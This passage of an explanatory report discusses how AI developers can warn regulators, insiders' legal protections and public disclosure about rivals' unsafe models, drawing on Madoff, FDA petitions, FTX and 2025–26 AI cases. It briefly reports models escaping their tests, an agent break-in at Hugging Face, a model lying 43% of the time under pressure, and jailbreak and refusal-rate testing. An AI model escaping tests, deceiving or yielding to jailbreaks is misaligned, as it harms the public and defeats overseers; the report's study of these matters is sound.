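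Markopolos took his analysis to the SEC's Boston office in May 2000. He tried again in March 2001, and the New York office decided within a day not to pursue it. In the autumn of 2005, after leaving Rampart, he sent a longer version titled *The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud*, which listed about 30 warning signs. Boston staff took it seriously and passed it to New York, which opened an investigation and later closed it without finding the fraud. Madoff confessed in December 2008, when he could no longer pay investors who wanted their money back. His customers' statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist.

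In August 2009 the SEC's inspector general published a report on the agency's failure to detect Madoff's fraud. He found that the agency had received six substantial complaints since 1992 and had carried out three examinations and two investigations, but that its staff had never competently checked whether the trades took place. He found no evidence that improper influence by senior officials had protected Madoff.

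Some of the staff discounted Markopolos because he was neither an employee of Madoff's nor an investor, and an examiner thought he hoped to make money from the case. His motives had no bearing on how many option contracts existed, and he had addressed them in his 2005 submission. He wrote that he might qualify for a reward if Madoff was trading illegally on inside knowledge of customers' orders, but expected nothing if Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, which he thought much more likely.

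The staff also focused on the wrong questions. Earlier examiners looked for illegal trading ahead of customers, which they knew how to detect. Later investigators spent much of their effort on whether Madoff should have registered as an investment adviser, an issue he resolved by registering. When his answers contradicted each other, investigators often accepted his explanations.

The investigators could have settled the matter with one request to the clearing house that held American shares. Madoff gave them his account number there in May 2006. He later told the inspector general that he had expected them to call it the following Monday and discover everything, but they didn't call. The clearing house's records would have shown a tiny fraction of the billions of dollars in shares that his customers thought they owned.

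Besides Markopolos, a hedge fund manager told the SEC in 2003 that Madoff's option trades didn't make sense. The SEC had two informed warnings from within the industry, but its offices shared information so poorly that two teams were examining Madoff at the same time without knowing it, until one learned about the other from Madoff.

### Drug companies that misused complaints

Regulators also have good reason to be suspicious of competitors. Anyone can file a "citizen petition" asking the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to take action on a medicine. Makers of brand-name drugs have often used these petitions to ask the FDA to require extra tests or conditions before approving a cheaper generic copy.

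A petition can be profitable even if it fails. Suppose a brand-name company would lose $2 million a day once a generic went on sale, and a petition costs $500,000 to prepare. The petition pays for itself if it delays the generic by six hours. A delay of 150 days would be worth $300 million.

Law professor Michael Carrier and co-author Carl Minniti studied petitions to the FDA from 2011 to 2015 that could have delayed a generic drug. The FDA denied about 92% of them. Many arrived shortly before the brand-name drug lost its legal protection from competition, when a delay would be most valuable. A denial doesn't prove bad faith, since an honest scientist can be wrong, but safety concerns alone don't easily explain the timing.

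The Federal Trade Commission accused the drug company ViroPharma of making 43 submissions to the FDA and filing three lawsuits to delay generic versions of its antibiotic Vancocin. The FDA rejected ViroPharma's arguments and approved the generics in 2012. The commission sued in 2017, but the courts dismissed the case because the alleged misconduct had ended years earlier. American competition law also broadly protects companies that petition the government, even for selfish reasons, unless the petition is a sham.

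Congress had tried to limit the abuse in 2007. The FDA may now delay a generic because of a petition only if the delay is necessary to protect public health, and it must answer the petition within 150 days. Petitioners must certify that they have included the unfavourable evidence they know of, state when they learned of the problem and name anyone paying them.

AI companies currently have less opportunity to abuse complaints this way. American developers don't generally need a regulator's approval to release a model, so a complaint to California doesn't automatically stop a rival's launch. If governments start licensing frontier models, they will need similar rules from the beginning, because delaying the leader by a few weeks could be worth a great deal to the company in second place.

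### Valisure and the heartburn drug

A company can be right about a danger even when it has a commercial interest and its test is flawed. In September 2019 Valisure, an online pharmacy that tested the medicines it sold, petitioned the FDA to recall ranitidine, a heartburn drug best known as Zantac. Valisure reported finding more than 3 million nanograms of NDMA, a probable carcinogen, in a single tablet, which was over 30,000 times the FDA's daily limit of 96 nanograms.

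Heat makes ranitidine produce NDMA, and Valisure's test heated the drug to about 130°C, so most of the NDMA in the headline figure had probably formed during the test. The FDA told laboratories to use a method that didn't need such heat, and its own tests found far less NDMA. Valisure knew about the heating problem and had also run cooler tests in artificial stomach fluid, where it found NDMA after adding a large amount of nitrite.

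Valisure's petition used a flawed method and greatly overstated the amount of NDMA in ranitidine, but it led the FDA to a real fault in the drug. Instead of dismissing the petition, the FDA kept testing and found that NDMA built up in ranitidine during storage, especially in warm places, and could exceed the limit before a patient took the drug. In April 2020 the FDA asked manufacturers to withdraw all ranitidine from the American market. It later gave ranitidine to 18 healthy volunteers and found no significant increase in the NDMA in their urine, which was evidence against the idea that the drug produces NDMA inside the body.

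An AI developer can make a similar mistake by testing a rival's model in conditions that create the behaviour it is looking for. Suppose the developer spends a week writing elaborate jailbreaks and then reports that the model gives harmful answers 90% of the time. The figure may be accurate for those prompts, but ordinary requests might get harmful answers only 2% of the time. The regulator needs both results. Otherwise the rival can discredit the whole report by showing that the 90% figure doesn't apply to normal use.

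### Writing a report the regulator can use

The report should begin with a test that the regulator can repeat without trusting the company that sent it. For a chatbot, the report needs the same details as a private warning, plus the settings and all the answers, including the harmless ones. The developer should also include its own model's results on the same test. If the rival's model fails 40 times out of 50 and the developer's own model fails 35 times, the regulator has learned about an industry-wide problem, and the developer needs to fix its own model too.

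If the developer can't run a test because the rival uses the model only internally, it should name the records that would settle the question. In the Madoff case, these were the clearing house's records. For an escaped agent, they might be the network logs of the company it attacked or a cloud provider that hosted it. Third-party records are especially useful because the rival can't easily alter them.

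The report should also disclose how the sender would benefit. The FDA's certificate is a good model, and an AI company could adopt it voluntarily. The company would list its products that compete with the rival's, any launch or share sale it has planned, any payments to the people who did the testing, and the date it first learned of the problem. A company that found a fault in March and reported it in September, a week before the rival's launch, should explain the delay. These disclosures won't remove suspicion, but they let the regulator consider the conflict of interest before the rival can use it to distract from the evidence.

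A complaint is stronger when it requests a specific action that the recipient has the power to take than when it asks an agency to "investigate" a company without saying what to look for, as many do. A developer could ask a testing institute to repeat 50 prompts within a week, or ask California's attorney general to obtain the logs behind a particular safety claim. A request to withdraw the model needs much stronger evidence than a request to check it. A developer that asks for both should explain which results would justify withdrawal.

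The developer should find out who is handling the report and tell each agency which others have received it, so the agencies can avoid repeating the SEC's mistake. It should also ask how to send dangerous material before attaching any. California exempts reports in its incident channel from public records requests, but a letter to another agency may not have the same protection, and the developer should not use ordinary email to send prompts that produce instructions for a biological weapon.

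## What if the warning comes from an insider?

The people who build an AI system usually learn about its dangers before regulators or competitors do. OpenAI, for example, saw its models escaping their tests weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

An employee of a rival may contact the developer directly, or the developer may have hired someone who used to work there. One of the developer's own employees may also believe that a rival's system is dangerous and that management is ignoring the problem. The law protects these people to different degrees, and mainly when they go to the authorities or their own managers. It gives very little protection to someone who brings a rival's secrets to the developer.

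### An employee of the rival

Suppose an engineer at a Californian AI company tells a friend at a competitor that her employer's new model explains how to make a nerve agent. She says that the misuse filter doesn't work and that the model launches on Monday, and she offers to send the test results.

California's SB 53 may protect an insider who reports her concerns, but the list of people she can report to under the law doesn't include competitors. A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for going to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate (Counsel Stack, *California § 1107.1*, 2025). She needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the state's frontier AI rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The company also can't use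 a contract to stop her from making such a report.

Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this definition could cover everyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct, including violations of SB 53. A salesperson could therefore be protected when reporting that the company had lied about its safeguards, but might not be when reporting a danger that broke no law.

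Contractors generally have neither protection, although AI companies often hire them to test models. According to a California Assembly analysis, changes to the bill removed contractors from its whistleblower provisions.

SB 53's high threshold for catastrophic harm also applies to whistleblowers, and the harm must come from a single incident. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a cyberattack of any size doesn't count if a person directs the model to carry it out.

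The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, an amount that a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat. If she shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

European law covers more people. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower directive has applied to reports of AI Act violations. It protects current and former employees, job applicants, contractors and suppliers' staff who have reasonable grounds for their reports. They may go directly to the authorities, and the AI Office has an online tool for anonymous reports. They may go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. But the directive protects reports about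 breaches of the law, so it may not cover a report about a new danger that no rule addresses. An engineer in San Francisco can send the AI Office a report, but if she is fired for it, she will probably struggle to use European law to get her job back.

The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a Senate bill led by Chuck Grassley, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report it to their managers, a regulator, law enforcement or Congress. Someone who suffered retaliation could get her job back and double her lost pay, and her employer could not force her into private arbitration.

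The federal bill sets no minimum number of deaths. If the engineer feared that a model would help someone kill thirty people, that toll would fall below SB 53's threshold, but she could still qualify under the bill.

As of June 2026, the bill's latest action was its referral to a Senate committee on 15 May 2025 (Legisletter, *S. 1792*, 2025). Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress treats the defence bill as essential, so this was the proposal's best chance of a vote. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether, without such a law, an OpenAI employee who had warned the government before the Hugging Face break-in would have been protected.

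### Trade secrets and former employees

The engineer's test results may contain trade secrets, such as details of how her employer trained the model. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a 2016 federal law, protects individuals who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also allows them to include trade secrets in a court filing under seal, but it does not protect disclosure to a competitor, even if the motive is public safety.

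SB 53 may stop the engineer's employer from punishing her for reporting a danger that breaks no law, but she may not qualify for the trade-secret immunity unless she suspects a violation of law. She needs advice from her own lawyer before she sends any documents, even to the government.

The company that receives the information also takes a risk. It can be liable for acquiring a trade secret if it knows, or should know, that the insider had a duty to keep it secret. Encouraging her to break that duty increases the risk. A court can award damages and order the company to stop using the information, which could affect its own models if its researchers have already seen the documents.

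A former employee of the rival can create the same problem after joining the developer. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, downloaded about 14,000 confidential files before leaving in January 2016. Uber bought his new company later that year, and Waymo, which had taken over Google's project, sued Uber. Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million, and Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret. The case did not involve whistleblowing, but a rival could make similar accusations if a new hire had the rival's safety tests on a laptop.

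The new hire can still report the danger to the authorities through her own lawyer. The European directive explicitly protects former employees, as the federal bill would. SB 53's whistleblower section refers only to a "covered employee", so its protection for people who have left is less clear. California's general law prohibits her new employer from punishing her for having reported illegal conduct at her previous company.

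If an insider leaves the rival to join the developer, her new colleagues shouldn't ask her where the rival's weaknesses are. They can run their usual tests on its public model without her help. If they test for one obscure fault a week after she arrives, the rival may argue that she gave them confidential information.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three AI safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety, while OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information.

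Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the outside organisations that examined OpenAI's records of the incident. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he said OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He said the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job.

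Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the researchers said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

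OpenAI told NPR that all three dismissed researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In an internal memo, a research leader strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside evaluators. METR declined to comment.

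The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company can have good reasons to dismiss someone who mishandles confidential files, and it may be unable to discuss the details. But if Korbak's account is accurate, his former colleagues can't know what he did wrong. Some will probably decide it is safest to tell evaluators as little as possible.

Other developers rely on evaluators such as METR to learn about rivals' internal systems. But METR isn't a government authority, and SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to it. The trade-secret immunity generally doesn't cover them either. An employee who tells an evaluator more than her employer intended could therefore lose her job without the protection she would have had for telling the attorney general.

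Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. That had not happened by mid-November, when OpenAI included METR among its embedded evaluators. It is harder to check whether the dismissals discouraged the three researchers' former colleagues from speaking freely, as the three had also feared.

### What companies promise their employees

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lets staff anonymously report possible violations of the policy. They can choose between at least two recipients, one of whom must be an executive who doesn't report to the official responsible for the policy. Anthropic promises to investigate, protect staff who report from retaliation and update its board every quarter.

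The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements (contracts that forbid criticism) to discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about it. It shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, so if the public version were misleading, many people inside the company could criticize it.

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in equity because he refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement when he left. OpenAI backed down after press coverage and released former employees from such terms. Later that year it published a policy that prohibits retaliation against employees who raise concerns, and it has a hotline for anonymous reports.

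In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies for an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. The dispute over Korbak's contact with METR might have been easier to resolve if OpenAI had adopted a clear rule for taking concerns to such an organisation.

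### The developer's own employees

Employees also worry about other companies' systems. NPR reports that a researcher at Anthropic resigned partly because of the Hugging Face break-in, then publicly warned about the direction of AI. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development.

SB 53 protects an employee who reports a rival developer less than it protects the rival's own staff. Its provision on catastrophic danger refers to "the frontier developer's activities", which appears to mean the employer's own. If an Anthropic engineer told the attorney general about a dangerous Google model, Anthropic could argue that this provision didn't protect him. He would be in a stronger position if he reasonably believed that Google had broken the law, because a California appeals court held in 2013 that the state's general whistleblower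 law can cover wrongdoing by third parties.

The European directive covers breaches at another organisation if the person reporting them has contact with it through work. An engineer who worked with the rival on a joint safety test might qualify, but one who only read about the rival in the news probably wouldn't. The proposed federal law could cover both engineers, since its definition of a danger isn't limited to any particular company's AI.

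Company policies have a similar gap. Anthropic's process handles violations of its own policy, which doesn't require it to warn rivals, so ignoring a rival's dangerous system isn't a violation. A developer could close the gap by appointing someone to receive employees' concerns about rivals' systems and answer them in writing within, say, five working days. If management decides not to act, the employee should be free to take the evidence to a regulator.

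The developer can give the insider permission in advance to share its own test results, since it owns them. It can't give permission to share information it received in confidence from another company, such as through the Frontier Model Forum.

### Paying for information

Protection from retaliation doesn't compensate whistleblowers for the years they may spend out of work, so some American laws also reward them. The SEC, the agency that Markopolos warned about Madoff, now pays people whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. They receive 10% to 30% of the money it collects, so a $500 million penalty could bring an award of $50 million to $150 million. Congress created the programme in 2010, and by 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2 billion.

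Outsiders can also qualify for an award. In 2016 the SEC gave more than $700,000 to a person who had never worked for the company involved but had analysed its conduct in detail. Only individuals can receive an award, so an AI developer can't collect one for exposing a competitor, though one of its employees might be able to. The tip would have to concern a violation of securities law, such as deceiving investors about a dangerous model, so the programme wouldn't apply if the company had told investors the truth about the danger.

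Rewards also attract weak reports. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, and two people sent more than half of them. An AI regulator that offered similar rewards would need enough technical staff to sort through the reports it received.

Dinesh Thakur's case against the Indian drug maker Ranbaxy shows how much an insider can contribute. In 2004 Thakur's manager asked him to check the company's data, and he found that Ranbaxy had invented or altered test results for medicines it sold around the world. Senior managers didn't correct the problem. Thakur resigned in 2005 and contacted the FDA, at first under a false name.

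In 2007 Thakur sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud involving public money and keep part of any money recovered. Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies in May 2013. The company agreed to pay $500 million: $150 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and $350 million to settle civil claims. Thakur received about $48.6 million.

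A competitor could have tested Ranbaxy's pills, but it would have struggled to discover that the company had invented its records. Thakur could explain to investigators what the records should have contained. Even so, the case took nearly eight years from his first contact with the agency, and patients kept taking the company's medicines during that time.

The federal AI bill would compensate people who suffered retaliation but wouldn't pay rewards. An engineer who gave up a highly paid job to report a danger would have to prove that her employer had punished her before she could recover anything.

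### The scientists who knew about He Jiankui

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He said he wanted to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned the experiment as unsafe and unnecessary, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

Several American scientists had known about He Jiankui's plans or the pregnancy. He told Matthew Porteus of Stanford University about his plans early in 2018. Porteus strongly objected and assumed that He would consult senior colleagues in China. Stephen Quake, who had supervised He at Stanford, urged him to get ethical approval. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised He's company, learned about the pregnancy by email in April. Mello disapproved and asked He to stop telling him about it, but remained an adviser for several more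 months.

None of the three publicly raised the alarm before the twins were born. They had objected privately, but He Jiankui ignored their advice, and they had no obvious international body to tell. They may also have felt bound to keep his confidence. Stanford later cleared its researchers of misconduct.

In 2021 a World Health Organization expert committee recommended a confidential channel for reporting genome-editing work that might be illegal, unregistered, unethical or unsafe. Mello could have forwarded the email to such a channel.

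AI researchers could easily find themselves in a similar position, since many have friends at competing companies who may mention a reckless experiment over dinner. The listener can object, as Porteus did, and assume that someone more senior will intervene. A developer can make its staff more likely to speak up by giving them the name of a lawyer to call if they hear something alarming about another company.

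### How to respond to the insider

In the nerve-agent example, the friend should decline the test results and tell the engineer to speak to a lawyer who represents her alone. The developer's lawyer represents the developer, whose interests may conflict with hers. The friend can also tell her how to contact the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. A regulator can demand the test results from her employer, so she may not need to copy anything.

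If she has already sent the file, the friend shouldn't open it, forward it or delete it. The developer's lawyers should keep it away from researchers and decide with outside counsel what to do with it. They should also record when it arrived and who had access to it.

The developer shouldn't offer the insider a job or money in return for information, since either would look like payment for secrets. Paying her lawyer directly would create a similar problem. The developer could instead donate to an independent organisation that helps whistleblowers from any AI company, including the developer's own.

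The developer also has to protect the insider's identity. If only three people at the rival know that the filter has failed, and the developer privately asks the rival about it the morning after her warning, the rival could easily identify her. Her lawyer can help decide whether the developer should contact the rival before the regulator does.

With the launch due on Monday, she needs to reach the authorities within hours. The developer's lawyer can find an official who will take her call over the weekend. If she is too frightened to call and her account is credible, the developer should warn the authorities itself, without naming her or passing on the file. This carries some legal risk, but a possible chemical attack justifies it. If the rival launches anyway, the developer can test the public model on Monday and report its own results.

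## Should it go public?

If a rival ignores a private warning and the authorities are slow, a developer can publish what it knows. A public warning reaches people whom the private channels miss. A hospital that uses the rival's chatbot to check drug doses can stop using it before the rival admits a problem. Business customers can demand a fix before they renew their contracts, and the rival's engineers may question their managers. Officials also find it harder to ignore a danger that voters have read about. California's attorney general began investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in became public.

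Going public usually ends private talks with the rival, because its lawyers take over from its engineers. Also, if competitors use every disclosed incident to advertise their own products, the next company to find an incident of its own has a reason to keep quiet. If the accusation is wrong, a correction will not reach everyone who read the original. Such mistakes become more likely when several companies are watching the same rival.

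### Grok 4's missing safety report

On 9 July 2025, Elon Musk's xAI released its Grok 4 model without a system card, a report on a model's safety tests. Researchers at two competitors soon objected in public. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor, but he called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the failure to publish a report "reckless", according to Nolan (2025) in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Marks wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly and whether the results called for more safeguards. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

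Anyone could check the main criticism, that xAI had not published a safety report, by looking for one. The criticism required no confidential information and gave criminals no useful information. The critics' side could be accused of double standards, since OpenAI had also released models before their safety reports were ready, but the criticism of xAI was still accurate.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, 42 days after the release. It suggests that Marks had asked a good question. With safeguards removed, the web version of Grok 4 scored 71% on a test of practical virology, on which human experts scored 22%. xAI said that it had added filters against biological and chemical weapons, and that with its safeguards on, the model answered at most 1% of harmful requests, even when users tried to jailbreak it. In a separate test of honesty under pressure, the model lied 43% of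 the time.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of the company's safety documents, pointed out that xAI's limit for this honesty test was 50%, so a model could lie almost half the time and still pass. It also noted that xAI had apparently added its instructions against misuse to the model only in late August. The public may therefore have spent six weeks using a model with expert-level knowledge of viruses and weaker protection than the card described.

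The criticism probably helped to produce the card, but xAI had other reasons to publish. It had promised more transparency at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and European rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. xAI then published a *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) in September and a *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November. By the end of the year, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) said that it complied with California's SB 53, so xAI's later reports may be due more to the law than to criticism.

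xAI has published more documents, but its reputation for safety has not improved. It fell from fourth to seventh in the Future of Life Institute's safety ranking and received a failing grade, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* says its main purpose is to describe what the model can do.

Microsoft gave a quieter public warning about Grok 4, which it offers through its cloud service. Microsoft's product page, *Grok 4*, says the company's own tests found the model less aligned than others it offered and more likely to produce harmful content. Microsoft had a commercial reason to play this down, so its warning is more believable than the same one from a competitor. A worried developer could give its evidence to companies that resell the rival's model and ask them to run their own tests.

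### Anthropic's claim about DeepSeek

Anthropic's criticism of the Chinese developer DeepSeek was much harder to check. In early February 2025, Dario Amodei told the podcast ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's model had done worse than basically any other in Anthropic's tests of whether models would produce bioweapons information that people can't easily find on Google or in textbooks. He said it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He didn't say which version Anthropic had tested, how many questions it had asked or how other models had scored. He also said he didn't think current models were "literally dangerous" in this way yet.

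In the same interview, Amodei argued for tighter controls on chip exports to China, which would have held DeepSeek back. His claim could still be true, but listeners had no evidence for it beyond his word.

In March, Anthropic (2025) told the White House that DeepSeek's R1 model had answered most questions about biological weapons, even when the questioner was clearly malicious. The first figures came in September, when Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark answered written questions from Congress. According to Clark's *Questions for the Record* (2025), R1-0528, a version of R1 released in May, refused four of Anthropic's 24 expert-level questions, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12.

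These figures came seven months after the interview and described a model that hadn't existed at the time. They support the claim that DeepSeek's models refused less often, although 24 questions are too few to show precisely how much less. The member of Congress who asked had said that Claude consistently refused such requests, but the Claude models answered about half of the questions. Clark didn't say whether the test included the filters that Anthropic runs outside the model, which might have blocked some of the answers. Anthropic kept the questions private, which was sensible given the subject, but it meant that nobody else could repeat the test.

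Researchers at Cisco, which sells security products, ran a test that others could repeat. They tested R1 on 50 prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and it blocked none of them. But Meta's Llama 3.1 405B failed to block 96%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o 86%. R1 came last, but it looked less exceptional than Amodei's description had suggested.

Steven Adler, who used to lead tests for dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, acknowledged in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* (2025) that Anthropic had an incentive to criticise DeepSeek, but he asked readers to suppose that Anthropic was right. A future DeepSeek model might be as capable as Claude Opus 4, have no guardrails, and be available for anyone to download. That was a good reason to discuss the problem in public before such a model existed.

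The publicity had little visible effect on DeepSeek. In September, Clark was still complaining that the company had published no policy requiring it to test its models for dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek is a Chinese company that gives its models away, so it has little to fear from the disapproval of American customers.

### Accusations in 2026

NDTV's *Don't Let Your Loved Ones Use It* reports that in January 2026 Musk told people not to let their loved ones use ChatGPT and shared a post that blamed the chatbot for nine deaths. Sam Altman called the cases "tragic and complicated" and said that almost a billion people used ChatGPT, some of them in fragile mental states. According to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman points fingers at Tesla Autopilot, Grok issues*, he also brought up images made with Grok and deaths involving the Autopilot system in Musk's Tesla cars. A count of deaths can be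 a reason to investigate, but neither man offered a test, and the count alone can't show whether the chatbot caused the deaths or whether a rival's chatbot would have done better with the same users.

The following month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's answers. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) reports Anthropic's count of more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Outsiders can't repeat that count because it comes from Anthropic's customer records. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a committee of Congress.

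Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* also claims that models copied in this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This was a prediction, and a refusal rate for each model would have been better evidence. Outsiders could test the claim by giving Claude and the suspected copies the same harmful requests.

By July, Anthropic was defending itself against suspicion about its motives. Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 had come close to the performance of leading American models, and dozens of companies had signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei denied trying to shield Anthropic's business from competition and said he had "never advocated" a ban. Anything Anthropic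 published that month about Kimi K3's dangers would have met the same suspicion.

The British and American governments supplied more credible evidence. On 23 July, their testing institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) gives margins of error and names one of the benchmarks, ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

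The institutes called their results preliminary. Some of the benchmarks were private, so outsiders could repeat only part of the work. The testers had also switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the scores don't show which product is safer to offer to the public. But the institutes told readers what they had measured and how uncertain the results were, which was more information than Musk or Anthropic gave with their accusations.

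### Binance and FTX

A public warning about a rival has rarely had a faster effect than in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Customers kept billions of dollars in FTX accounts. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned a trading firm called Alameda Research. FTX had issued its own token, FTT, whose price depended largely on confidence in FTX. Binance, a bigger exchange and an early investor in FTX, received a large quantity of FTT when it gave up its stake in 2021.

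On 2 November, the news site CoinDesk reported that billions of dollars of Alameda's assets were in the token FTT. If FTT's price fell, Alameda could be in serious trouble. On 6 November the head of Binance, Changpeng Zhao, announced on Twitter that Binance would sell its remaining FTT, worth more than $500 million, because of "recent revelations". He said Binance would sell gradually and that the sale was not a move against a competitor. He also said he wouldn't support people who lobbied against others in the industry behind their backs, which many readers took as a reference to Bankman-Fried.

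Bankman-Fried said customers withdrew about $5 billion that day. On 7 November he wrote that a competitor was spreading false rumours and that FTX was fine. But Alameda had been using FTX customers' money, and about $8 billion was missing. FTX stopped paying withdrawals on 8 November. Binance offered to buy it the same day, then pulled out on 9 November after looking at its finances. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, five days after Zhao's announcement. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

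Zhao had drawn attention to a real weakness at FTX and helped to destroy one of his main competitors. Bankman-Fried tried to use their rivalry to make people forget the weakness. Customers who accepted his argument and left their money at FTX on 7 November could not withdraw it the next day. A rival's motive is a reason to check its warning, but these customers would have done better to find out whether FTX still had their money.

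Even so, Zhao hadn't shown that any money was missing, and he may not have known that it was. He announced a large sale, which pushed down the price of the token Alameda depended on, so his warning revealed the danger but also made it worse.

Zhao offered to buy FTX two days later but couldn't restore confidence, and the FTT that Binance still held lost most of its value. The damage spread to companies that had done business with FTX and Alameda, including the lender BlockFi, which went bankrupt before the end of the month. Most FTX customers eventually recovered more than the dollar value of their accounts at the time of the bankruptcy, but they waited years and missed a large rise in cryptocurrency prices.

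Binance itself pleaded guilty in November 2023 to breaking American anti-money-laundering laws and agreed to pay more than $4 billion. A year later, the managers of FTX's bankruptcy sued Binance and Zhao, claiming among other things that his posts had been misleading and that he had meant to ruin FTX.

The comparison with AI is imperfect, and the difference should make developers more careful about making accusations. An exchange that really holds all its customers' money can pay everyone who asks for it, so the rush of withdrawals tested whether FTX was honest. But a frightening rumour could lose a careful AI developer as many customers as a careless one, and the public would still not know whose model was dangerous. An AI company that accuses a competitor therefore has to provide a way to test the claim.

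### The danger of naming the weak model

A true warning about an unsafe system can help people who want to misuse it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. If a developer announces that a competitor's chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent, parents and employers will know to avoid it, but would-be poisoners will also know which chatbot to use.

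Whether naming the model does more harm than good depends largely on how quickly the rival can fix it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people make ten attempts a week to get dangerous help from the model, and that the fault would last 40 weeks if nobody mentioned it, for a total of 400 attempts. If a developer names the model, attempts rise to 80 a week, but public pressure may force an early repair. A repair after three weeks would limit the total to 240 attempts, while one after ten weeks would allow 800. In this example, publicity reduces misuse only if the rival fixes the fault in less than five weeks.

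Going public is harder to justify for an open-weight model, since a repair doesn't reach copies people have already downloaded. Companies that sell DNA or chemicals may need a warning, but the developer can contact most of them privately. Secrecy stops being useful once criminals have found the weakness themselves. If instructions for getting around the model's safeguards are already circulating on public forums, a public warning gives potential victims more new information than it gives attackers.

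The model's abilities matter too. When Amodei said that DeepSeek's model had no blocks, he also thought that such models couldn't yet do much to help someone build a weapon, so the statement was probably fairly safe. Saying the same about a model with expert-level virology skills would be riskier, because people who want to build a weapon could learn which model to use.

A developer can often publish a finding without publishing the recipe. It can:

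- wait until the rival has fixed the fault, or until a deadline it set in advance has passed;
- give the number of prompts and the failure rate, but keep back the prompts and answers;
- describe the subject broadly, as "biological weapons" rather than a particular virus or laboratory step;
- let a government institute or independent evaluator rerun the full test and announce whether it got the same result;
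- demonstrate the weakness with harmless requests, if the same filter is supposed to block those too.

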